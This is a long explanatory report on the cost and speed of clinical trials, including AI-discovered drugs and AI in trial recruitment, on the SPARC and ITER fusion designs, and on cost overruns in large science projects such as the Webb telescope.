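RECOVERY was a platform trial, in which researchers test several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them as results arrive. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that six large platform trials recruited about 135,000 people with over $100 million in funding. That is at least about $740 per person, compared with about $53,000 in an average Phase 3 trial. The Covid trials were cheaper partly because hospitals were already treating the patients and many of the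 drugs were old and cheap. A company testing a new molecule would need to monitor its safety much more closely.

Most Covid researchers worked less efficiently. Glasziou and colleagues cite a survey of 200 American treatment trials, in which the late-phase trials had less than a 25% chance of detecting a 20% cut in deaths. More than 250 trials worldwide tested hydroxychloroquine, which didn't work. If researchers had combined these into a few large trials, they could have got answers sooner without new technology. Even RECOVERY recruited only about 15% of Covid patients in hospital, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*.

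Sharing a comparison group also reduces the number of patients needed. Four separate trials of four drugs need eight groups, but one trial with a shared comparison group needs five. Shared comparison groups are common in adaptive trials, whose designers set rules in advance for changing the trial as data come in. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that wider use of adaptive designs would cut development costs by 23%, and that simpler protocols would cut them by 22%. The two savings overlap, so they can't be added.

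### Substitute endpoints

Researchers can also shorten the wait for results by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Sertkaya and Berger estimate the potential saving from these substitute endpoints at 13%, but the endpoints can be misleading.

In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors knew were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with placebos. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebos. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, doctors would have concluded that the drugs worked.

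Researchers can trust a substitute for the real outcome only if earlier trials measured both. AI can help search data from those trials for candidates, but it can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded. A substitute that worked for one type of drug may fail for another.

### The Covid vaccine trials

Pfizer and BioNTech started the main trial of their Covid vaccine on 27 July 2020 and had their final efficacy result less than four months later. About 44,000 people took part. The result depended on just 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The trial was quick partly because the vaccine worked very well and the virus was spreading fast.

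Companies also saved time by overlapping stages they would normally run one after another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing could begin during the trials. But the FDA still wanted half the participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their last dose, which extra money could not shorten.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

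The most widely cited evidence is a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, or 88%, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded.

Whether 40% is an improvement depends on the comparison. BCG considered it close to the historical average, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current industry average of 29%. The AI figure comes from only ten completed trials, four of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. That range is too wide to tell whether AI has improved the success rate.

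*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if the target has little to do with the disease.

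Even the Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI companies have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply many of the results themselves.

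If the advantage is real, it would save a modest amount. In the government cost model, about 60% of drugs pass Phase 1. Raising that to 88%, with no change in later stages, would cut the $516 million cost per approved drug by about $60 million. Raising the Phase 2 pass rate from 35% to 50% would cut it by nearly $90 million.

Several AI-discovered drugs have failed for the same reasons other drugs do. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

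### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is probably the clearest example of a drug that AI helped invent from the start. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and then design a molecule that blocks it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing. Drug developers often need three to six years to get from a target to the first human trial, but that includes the safety testing, which Insilico's 18 months do not.

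In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath) rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo, Respiratory Therapy reports. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. The uncertainty range for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml, according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

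Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients in China and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. Even if it had enrolled all of them on the first day, it would not have had the results until September 2027.

Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant, a drug for the same disease, also needed a 52-week trial with about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose preserved significantly more lung capacity than a placebo, but the 120 mg dose did not reach statistical significance. If the company had tested only the higher dose, it might have abandoned the drug.

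Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its inventors used physics simulations and machine learning to design it, so whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

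In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, versus 14% for a rival pill. About 85 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference that large. But Takeda's Phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients, because a company also has to show that a drug is safe and works in different kinds of patients.

### AI in recruitment and comparison groups

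AI can read medical records and match patients to trials. In a small test in 2024, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found that a system called TrialGPT cut the time needed to screen patients by about 43%. Matching patients this way could also help a hospital find eligible patients it would have missed, but those patients still have to agree to take part. For a very rare disease, there may be too few eligible patients worldwide to fill a trial.

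AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each new patient would do without the drug, and researchers use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients. If r is the correlation between the predictions and the actual results, then:

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)

If predictions of patients' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcomes, adjusting for them reduces the number of patients a trial needs from 525 per group to 394. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn. The trial keeps its real comparison group, so poor predictions reduce the number of patients needed by less but don't bias the result.

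Replacing the comparison group entirely with simulated patients would save more but is much riskier. Care for Covid patients changed quickly during 2020, for example, so a model trained on patients from March could have made a useless drug look effective in June. Either method would make recruitment faster, but a 52-week trial would still need 52 weeks of follow-up.

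## Can a small fusion machine do the job of ITER?

The countries building ITER in southern France want it to produce ten times as much fusion power as they put into heating its fuel. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is building a machine called SPARC near Boston with roughly 2% of ITER's volume. CFS hopes SPARC will reach about the same ratio.

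Both machines are tokamaks, which hold a hot plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a strong field can keep the plasma off the walls. The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At around 100 million degrees, their nuclei move fast enough to merge, and each merger produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes the field with four-fifths of the energy, while the helium nucleus stays and heats the plasma.

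Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that the plasma absorbs from outside. ITER should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10. The helium nuclei produced by fusion would supply another 100 MW of heating, so the plasma would mostly heat itself. Q leaves out the electricity that runs the magnets, pumps and heating equipment. A machine with a Q just above 1 would therefore use far more electricity than it could generate.

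No tokamak has reached a Q of 1. JET, a European machine in England, set the record of about 0.67 in 1997. The National Ignition Facility in California passed 1 in 2022, but it heats its fuel with lasers. Kaufman reports in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* that the facility has repeated the result 11 times.

### Size or magnetic field

A larger plasma keeps its heat for longer, because it has less surface for its volume. A stronger magnetic field helps because it can hold the plasma at a higher pressure. Physicists call the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic field's pressure β (beta).

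Magnetic pressure rises with the square of the field. Fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the plasma's pressure, because two nuclei have to meet and hotter nuclei merge more easily. Putting these together:

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ β² × field⁴

Gain depends on the plasma's density, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat. In *Smaller & Sooner*, Whyte, Minervini and colleagues (2016) calculated that the product of the three grows as radius^1.3 × field³. This holds for tokamaks that have the same shape, run equally close to their stability limits and send the same fusion power through each square metre of wall. Under those conditions, doubling the field raises the product as much as making the machine five times as wide, which would increase its volume about 120-fold.

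A larger machine costs more because it needs more of almost everything. In *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Shankland, 2026), Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at CFS, says that cost rises "very strongly with volume" and that doubling the pressure lets designers cut the volume to a quarter.

### Comparing the two designs

Most of the figures below come from *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020). The plasma is shaped like a doughnut, and its major radius is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the ring.

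| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 6.2 m | 1.85 m |
| Field in the middle of the plasma | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla |
| Plasma volume | About 830 m³ | About 20 m³ |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | 140 MW |
| Fusion power per cubic metre | 0.6 MW | 7 MW |
| Gain (Q) | 10 | 11 |
| Length of a full-power pulse | 400 seconds | 10 seconds |

SPARC's magnetic field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's. If fusion power per cubic metre rose with the fourth power of the field, SPARC would produce 28 times as much per cubic metre as ITER, but it is designed to produce only about 12 times as much.

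The main reason is that SPARC would run at a β of 1.2%, about half of ITER's design value of around 2.5%. Since power depends on β squared, this alone would reduce the factor of 28 to between six and seven. SPARC's designers expect the fuel to be densest in the middle of the plasma, where it is also hottest, and this probably makes up some of the loss. ITER's designers assumed a nearly even density.

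The low β gives SPARC a safety margin, and so does its density, which would be only 37% of the usual limit. A plasma that gets too close to these limits can collapse within milliseconds and dump its energy on the walls. Physicists call this a disruption. CFS has therefore used part of the benefit of its stronger magnets to make the plasma easier to control.

SPARC's design also includes a mode with the field reduced to 8 tesla, which shows the effect of field strength at a fixed size. The fourth-power rule predicts that fusion power would fall by a factor of 5.4. β is also slightly lower in this mode, which brings the predicted fall to nearly eightfold. In Creely and colleagues' detailed calculation, fusion power falls from 140 MW to 17 MW, or just over eightfold.

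### Why ITER couldn't use a stronger field

ITER's designers used the best superconductor they could get in large quantities, the same compound of niobium and tin that CERN has considered for its next proton collider. In the 1990s the practical limit for a fusion magnet made of it was about 13 tesla at the wire. The field is much weaker in the plasma, because it falls with distance from the centre of the doughnut's hole and the plasma has to sit some way out from the coils. Whyte and colleagues give a field of about 11 tesla at ITER's coils, which leaves 5.3 tesla in the middle of the plasma.

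A tokamak with a 5.3 tesla field needs a major radius of about 6 m to reach a Q of 10. Creely and colleagues therefore describe ITER as the smallest machine that could have reached its target with the magnets of its time.

Copper magnets offered a way round the limit. American and Italian physicists designed several copper machines with fields of 9 to 13 tesla and major radii of 1.3 to 2.6 m, and predicted gains (Q) of 5 or more, but nobody built them. Copper has electrical resistance, so the coils heat up and can run only in short pulses, and in a power plant they would use too much of the electricity. Creely and colleagues think these machines would probably have passed a Q of 1. If so, governments could have had that result decades ago from a much smaller machine.

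### High-temperature superconducting tape

SPARC's magnets use a tape coated with rare-earth barium copper oxide (REBCO), a high-temperature superconductor. These materials are called "high-temperature" because some of them work in liquid nitrogen at about −196°C, while niobium-tin needs liquid helium at about −269°C. Fusion engineers keep the tape colder than it needs to be to superconduct, because it can then carry much more current in a strong magnetic field.

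The current that niobium-tin can carry falls exponentially as the magnetic field rises, whereas REBCO loses little even above 20 tesla. At around 22 tesla, REBCO can carry about 100 times as much current as niobium-tin. A REBCO coil therefore needs less superconductor, which leaves more room for steel.

The steel that supports the coil is now a harder problem than the superconductor. At 20 tesla, the magnetic field pushes on the coil with about 1,600 times atmospheric pressure, compared with about 480 times at 11 tesla. A better superconductor doesn't reduce that force, so the strength of the structure limits how much higher designers can raise the field.

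In 2021, CFS and MIT tested a large model coil that reached 20 tesla. The test showed that a coil could work without insulation between the turns of tape, but the coil's field was steady. A tokamak also needs magnets whose field changes quickly, especially the central solenoid, a coil in the hole of the doughnut-shaped plasma that drives a current through it. CFS tested a model of that type in 2024. By August 2026, it had also tested 13 of the 18 D-shaped magnets that go around SPARC's plasma, and an engineer there called them "basically the same thing", according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

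The cost of a high-gain tokamak thus depended partly on technique, but better thinking alone would not have made ITER small. Its designers already knew that a stronger field would allow a smaller machine, and American fusion researchers had pointed out REBCO's potential by 2003. The researchers had to wait until manufacturers could make enough good tape. AI might have shortened that wait by finding a better way to make the tape, but somebody would still have had to build the production lines and test the coils.

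Chinese researchers are working on both types of machine. In July 2026 they completed tests on a high-temperature superconducting solenoid for a compact device. On the same day they accepted a 582-tonne magnet, larger than any of ITER's, for a ring of magnets that would produce a 6.5-tesla field in the plasma (Li and Tao, 2026, *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*).

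### ITER's cost and delays

When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma to appear in 2016. By 2016 they had moved the first plasma to 2025 and the first use of deuterium and tritium to 2035.

They missed the 2025 date too. The pandemic delayed suppliers, and engineers found faults in parts that had already arrived. Some sections of the steel vacuum vessel, which surrounds the plasma, had edges too uneven to weld together as planned, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. In 2024 the ITER Organization presented a new plan that added about €5 billion, as much as the 2006 estimate for the whole machine, without adjusting for inflation. Research would begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

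The delay to research is somewhat shorter than these dates suggest. Under the 2016 plan, the first plasma would have been a brief test in an unfinished machine, followed by years of assembly. The 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete machine. Operation with deuterium and tritium, which ITER needs to reach its target gain, is now planned for four years later than before.

Europe pays for about 45% of ITER's construction. In October 2025 the EU's auditors warned that the EU's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, and they doubted whether it could meet its commitments (Feore 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). If every partner's costs were proportional to its share, the total would be about €57 billion. Whyte and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the United States would pay at least $4 billion for its 9% share, which would imply a total of at least $44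 billion. Neither total is reliable, because the partners' prices differ and Europe, as the host, also pays for most of the buildings.

Assembly has gone better since the new plan. Workers are assembling the vacuum vessel and its surrounding magnets from nine modules, and they installed the sixth almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). Europe finished the last of its vessel sections in October (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). In late November, workers lowered the seventh module between two others with less than 5 cm to spare on each side. The last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Workers will then still have to weld the vessel together, fit its interior and connect the systems around it.

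European officials are making plans before the results are in. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to have rules and financing ready by 2034, five years before ITER is due to use tritium, so that companies can build commercial fusion plants. The strategy doesn't favour any type of machine.

### SPARC's budget and schedule

CFS has raised about $4 billion, including $1.8 billion after the 2021 magnet test, $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in the summer of 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026)). Bob Mumgaard, CFS's chief executive, told reporters that he would love to do fusion in his garage for $10 million, but that the laws of nature don't allow it.

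The construction magazine ENR reports an estimated cost of $500 million for the SPARC complex. That probably leaves out much of the work that made SPARC possible, such as developing the magnets. CFS's fundraising provides a rough upper limit. The company had raised about $3 billion before the 2026 round, and it plans to spend the new money entirely on ARC, its first power plant, according to Fusion Energy Base. Even if all of the earlier $3 billion went into SPARC, that would be about a tenth of Europe's share of ITER's cost.

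Taxpayers paid for much of the knowledge behind SPARC. Several of CFS's leaders worked on Alcator C-Mod, a compact high-field tokamak at MIT that set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation in 2016. Governments have built more than 150 tokamaks since the 1960s, and CFS used their data, along with physics worked out for ITER, to predict how SPARC will perform. A company without any of this knowledge could not have built SPARC for $3 billion. But ITER drew on most of the same research, so publicly funded research doesn't explain why SPARC is so much cheaper than ITER.

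SPARC is also late. In 2020 its designers planned to finish the design, build the machine and get it ready in the four years from 2021, so that it could start in about 2025. By January 2026 CFS expected the first plasma in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote in August that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", but Mumgaard had said a few weeks earlier that assembly would finish in early to mid-2027. CFS was still building the machine at the end of September and had not announced a first plasma by early December.

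The company's progress reports point to the later part of that range. *Our Fusion Future* (Mumgaard, 2025) reported that SPARC was 60% complete in July 2025, and it was about 80% complete a year later. At the same pace, the last fifth would take until the middle of 2027. It could take longer, because the final stage includes getting all the systems to work together for the first time.

If SPARC starts running in 2027, it will have taken nine years from the beginning of its design. JET also took nine, and TFTR, a large American tokamak of the same era, took seven. Under the current plan, ITER will have taken 33 years from the signing of the agreement to its first use of tritium. In that time a team working at JET's pace could build three machines in a row and use what it learned from each to design the next. Whyte and colleagues make a related case for several small machines, which would let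 researchers try different designs at once instead of relying on one.

### How reliable is the projected gain?

SPARC's gain of 11 comes from the same kind of formula that ITER's designers used. Physicists collected data from many tokamaks and fitted an equation for how long a plasma keeps its heat, given its size, current, density, magnetic field and heating power. For a new plasma, they multiply the result by a factor, H, which equals 1 if the plasma keeps its heat for as long as the equation predicts.

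If SPARC's plasma keeps its heat as long as predicted (H = 1), the machine reaches a fusion gain, Q, of 11. If the plasma keeps its heat for only 70% as long, Q is still above 2. Q falls much faster than H because a plasma that loses heat faster produces less fusion, and so gets less heat from the helium nuclei that fusion makes.

Creely and colleagues also calculated that, at full field but without H-mode, a state in which the edge of the plasma becomes a good insulator, SPARC would produce 55 MW with a Q of 2.2. In H-mode at 8 tesla, Q would be 1.6, so CFS has more than one way to get Q above 1.

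The prediction has some support from experiments. Plasmas of different sizes should behave alike if certain ratios match, much as a small model in a wind tunnel can stand in for an aircraft. Creely and colleagues found 25 JET experiments whose ratios came close to SPARC's. A separate simulation based on the physics of turbulence predicted a gain similar to the fitted formula's.

But a Q of 11 would be about 16 times the tokamak record, and no tokamak has produced a plasma that mostly heats itself. Fast helium nuclei could create waves that push heat or particles out of the plasma, and impurities from the walls could cool it. Creely and colleagues say impurity levels vary a lot between machines, which makes the prediction considerably less certain. A Q above 2 looks likely if the magnets and other systems work as designed, but a Q near 11 is more of a hope. ITER's Q of 10 is also a projection,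 and ITER would run closer to the limits at which a plasma becomes unstable.

### What SPARC can't test

SPARC's pulses last 10 seconds at full power, compared with 400 seconds for ITER. Ten seconds is fairly long for the plasma. It would lose its heat in about 0.8 seconds without fresh heating, and its electric current should settle into a stable pattern within about 5 seconds. Physicists could therefore learn how a burning plasma behaves, but they would learn much less about walls and cooling systems that have to work for months.

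Removing heat is harder in a small machine with a strong field. Heat leaves the plasma in a thin layer at its edge and flows to the divertor, a set of armoured surfaces that also removes the helium. A stronger field makes the layer thinner. Whyte and colleagues estimate that the intensity of the heat flow is proportional to heating power × field ÷ radius. By that estimate, the design figures imply that the flow in SPARC would be about twice as intense as in ITER.

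They argue that small machines nevertheless have an advantage here. Their formula gives a less intense heat flow for the smaller, higher-field of two power plants that have the same gain and send the same fusion power through each square metre of wall. SPARC and ITER don't meet that condition, because SPARC would send about three times as much fusion power through each square metre. SPARC can withstand the heat partly because it would switch off after 10 seconds, which a power plant can't do.

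Neutrons do slower damage, knocking atoms out of place in steel and other materials, which become brittle or swell. A compact plant puts more neutrons through each square metre of wall, so its inner parts would wear out sooner. SPARC won't run long enough to show how soon, and even ITER's walls will suffer much less damage than a commercial plant's would.

ARC's designers want to replace the damaged parts regularly. Its magnets would have joints, so that workers could open them, lift out the whole vacuum vessel and put in a new one. This could make the damage tolerable, but the company still needs to know whether a vessel lasts for months or years. Finding out means waiting for the damage to build up, unless researchers build a neutron source much more intense than the plant itself.

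Tritium supply may be the tightest constraint. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature. A full-power SPARC pulse would burn about 2.5 milligrams, but a plant producing 1,000 MW of fusion power would burn about 56 kg a year. The world's civilian stock is around 25–30 kg, most of it from Canadian-designed nuclear reactors.

A fusion plant therefore has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. A neutron that hits a lithium nucleus can split it into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons when hit.

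The blanket has to be about a metre thick to catch enough of the neutrons, however strong the magnets are. This is one reason ARC can't be as small as SPARC. Creely and colleagues say ARC would be about the size of JET. CFS published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's plasma physics in June 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). Fusion Energy Base reports that the company expects the plant to cost billions of dollars, not tens of billions.

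SPARC has no tritium-breeding blanket, while ITER's partners plan to test small sections of several blanket designs in ITER. CFS is looking elsewhere for data on breeding tritium, and in July 2026 it became the first international partner in LIBRTI, a British government programme on breeding tritium from lithium (Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026)). The company wants ARC to supply electricity in the early 2030s, several years before ITER is due to produce enough neutrons for its blanket tests.

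## How much of the cost of big science is overrun and not physics?

The SSC, the LHC and ITER all cost far more than their planners first estimated. A project's cost overrun is its final cost minus the estimate on which its funders approved it, adjusted for inflation. Part of an overrun can be waste, such as paying a team to wait for a late component. The rest is money the machine would have needed anyway but the planners left out of their estimate.

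### How common overruns are

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected cost records for many kinds of large projects, and reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine out of ten cost more than planned. The Channel Tunnel went 80% over its estimate after inflation, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400%. His *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The rail projects among them cost an average of 44.7% more than estimated at the time of the decision to build, so the overrun was about 31% of the final bill.

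Overruns look smaller in the Netherlands, where roads, railways, bridges and tunnels went over their estimates by 16.5% on average, according to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Individual projects ranged from 40% under to 164% over. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) reports that the projects that went over did so by 39% on average, and those that came in under did so by 14%. That would mean a little under 60% of the projects went over, compared with nine in ten of Flyvbjerg's 258. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues included every project for which they could get data, so their sample isn't random.

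A few projects can account for much of the total overrun. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that the most common result for a computing project was to finish roughly on budget, but that projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. In the worst case, a project estimated at $1,500 cost $425,000.

NASA's overruns are also concentrated in a few projects. Three of 53 major projects accounted for almost half of all overruns since 2009, according to GAO's *NASA* (2025), an annual review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Most projects that NASA finished building in that period avoided significant overruns. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the 18 projects under development were a combined $4.7 billion over budget. Orion, a capsule for astronauts, accounted for almost three-quarters of that.

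These totals can fall without any project getting cheaper. NASA's combined overrun dropped from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion in a year. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes the drop mainly to two finished projects leaving its project list, and Orion will be the next to leave.

The Department of Energy has a mixed record on overruns. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008) found that the department's Office of Science, which pays for American colliders, had kept most of its projects within budget and on schedule. But overruns on major construction for the department's nuclear weapons agency rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

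Overruns probably don't explain why frontier instruments have become so much more expensive. Flyvbjerg found that overruns had stayed about the same size for 70 years. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) later found that they had grown for dams and shrunk for railways, with no clear trend for six other project types. If scientific machines followed a similar pattern, overruns raised the price of the old ones as well as the new ones. Even an overrun that doubled a machine's cost would be small next to the 20- to 35-fold real increase in the cost of the leading collider between 1960 and 2000.

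### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope observes infrared light from some of the earliest galaxies. The cost estimates up to 2005 come from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), and most of the later ones come from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021).

| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
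| 1997 | $0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 2001 | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 |
| 2002 | $2.5 billion | 2010 |
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | About 2012 |
| 2009 (official baseline) | $5.0 billion | June 2014 |
| 2010 (review panel) | $6.5 billion | September 2015 |
| 2011 | $8.8 billion | October 2018 |
| 2018 | $9.7 billion | March 2021 |

Webb launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $10 billion (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024). General inflation since 1997 was about 70%, and the mirror had shrunk from 8 m wide to 6.5 m. The early estimates were never plausible. Adjusted for inflation, $1 billion in 2001 was about a quarter of what NASA had spent to build and launch the Hubble Space Telescope, which has a much smaller mirror.

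NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010), written by a panel of outside experts and NASA staff, praises the engineering and blames budgeting and management for the telescope's cost overruns. The budget NASA approved in 2008 left out problems the team already knew about. NASA's leaders thought they had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for about $5 billion, but the panel concluded that they had no chance.

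The reserve for surprises was also budgeted too late. The NASA centre in charge of Webb normally required 25% each year, but the 2009 budget had 17%, while the budgets for 2011 to 2013 had over 90%. When something went wrong, the team had to postpone other work. The panel found that postponed work typically costs two to three times as much, because it holds up other tasks.

The next big increase came during testing, and a second review board described what went wrong (NASA, 2018). Technicians had cleaned the spacecraft's valves with the wrong solvent. A technician wired a test incorrectly, an inspector took the technician's word that the wiring was right, and the test sent too high a voltage through the pressure sensors. Fasteners also came loose when engineers exposed the spacecraft to the noise of a simulated launch.

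The board blamed human error, hidden faults, inexperience, excessive optimism and the telescope's complexity. Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay* reports that the board's chairman, Tom Young, attributed about $600 million of the extra cost to human errors.

The mistakes were expensive mainly because of the time they took to fix. The board estimated that a 29-month delay would cost about $1 billion, based on Webb's spending of $34.7 million a month. NASA raised its own estimate by $828 million. According to GAO, about 1,100 people were still working on the project in October 2020. NASA couldn't release many of these workers because most of the remaining tests had to be done in sequence.

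### Mars Sample Return

NASA's Perseverance rover has spent five years collecting rock samples on Mars. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring them to Earth with a lander and an orbiter. In 2020 NASA expected its programme to cost $2.5–3 billion. The estimate reached $6.2 billion in 2022 and $7.4 billion in 2023, according to an audit that Behind the Black's *Inspector General* quotes.

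In September 2023 a review board found "a near zero probability" that the lander and orbiter for NASA's Mars Sample Return project would be ready to launch in 2027 or 2028, SpaceNews reported. The board said the project's budget and schedule had been unrealistic from the beginning. By April 2024 the project was estimated to cost $11 billion and return the samples in 2040, which NASA's administrator called too expensive and too far away (Behind the Black's *NASA admits that its Mars Sample Return project needs new ideas*).

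*The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026) reports that Congress ended the programme in January 2026 and that by August no approved mission existed to collect the samples. In November a Senate subcommittee backed the idea again, as practice for sending people to Mars rather than as a separate science mission, but its recommendation does not provide funding (*Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026).

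GAO's overrun totals include none of Mars Sample Return's cost growth, because GAO measures overruns from a project's official baseline. NASA sets that baseline after the preliminary design, and Mars Sample Return never reached that point.

### Why projects overrun

Planners tend to assume that most things will go right. From July 2017 to March 2018, the Webb team completed only about half of its scheduled tasks. In 2019 NASA calculated that the telescope had a 12% chance of meeting its March 2021 launch date, but the agency didn't announce a new date until July 2020.

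**Low estimates that win approval.** Flyvbjerg argues that projects compete for money, so the ones with the most flattering figures get built. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because a government that picks the cheapest-looking of ten proposals will probably pick one whose planners underestimated the cost. Webb's planners seem to have worked backwards from the money available. The 2010 panel found that the budget the planners presented for approval repeated the president's latest budget request.

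Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of an unproven component until engineers have made it work. The worst Dutch overrun, 164%, was on the country's first bored tunnel. Webb's team struggled with several new technologies from 2002 to 2008, which is partly why its early estimates were so poor. Projects also tend to settle on one concept before anyone has properly examined the alternatives.

**Yearly budgets.** Suppose a telescope needs $1 billion worth of parts and a team that costs $100 million a year until the work is finished. The team's wages come out of each year's budget first, so:

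total cost = cost of parts × yearly budget ÷ (yearly budget − yearly staff cost)

| Yearly budget | Left for parts each year | Time to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $200 million | 5 years | $1.5 billion |
| $200 million | $100 million | 10 years | $2.0 billion |
| $150 million | $50 million | 20 years | $3.0 billion |

Halving the yearly budget from $300 million to $150 million doubles the total cost of the same telescope. Managers can limit the increase by moving staff to other projects, but they may need them back. In 2018 Webb's main contractor, Northrop Grumman, was trying to bring back key engineers who had moved to other work.

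International partners often contribute equipment instead of money, as they do for ITER. This saves the lead country money, but that country can't easily replace a partner that is late. Europe provided the rocket for the Webb telescope, and in 2021 NASA expected a further delay because the same type of rocket had behaved unexpectedly on two other flights. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with India, waited three months in 2025 while India investigated a failure on a different launch, and NASA's costs rose by $11 million.

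### Projects that stayed near budget

NASA launched IMAP, a probe that studies particles from the sun and the edge of the solar system, in September 2025, three months before its deadline and with $22 million of its development reserve left. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the development cost of the James Webb Space Telescope had grown by 140%, compared with an average of 14.6% for the other 14 NASA projects at the same stage.

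The projects that do well are mostly smaller and less complicated. GAO says NASA still has trouble controlling costs on its most expensive and highest-priority projects. IMAP also had enough reserve when it needed it, unlike Webb. A generous reserve makes it easier to finish on budget, so a project can look well managed partly because its estimate was high.

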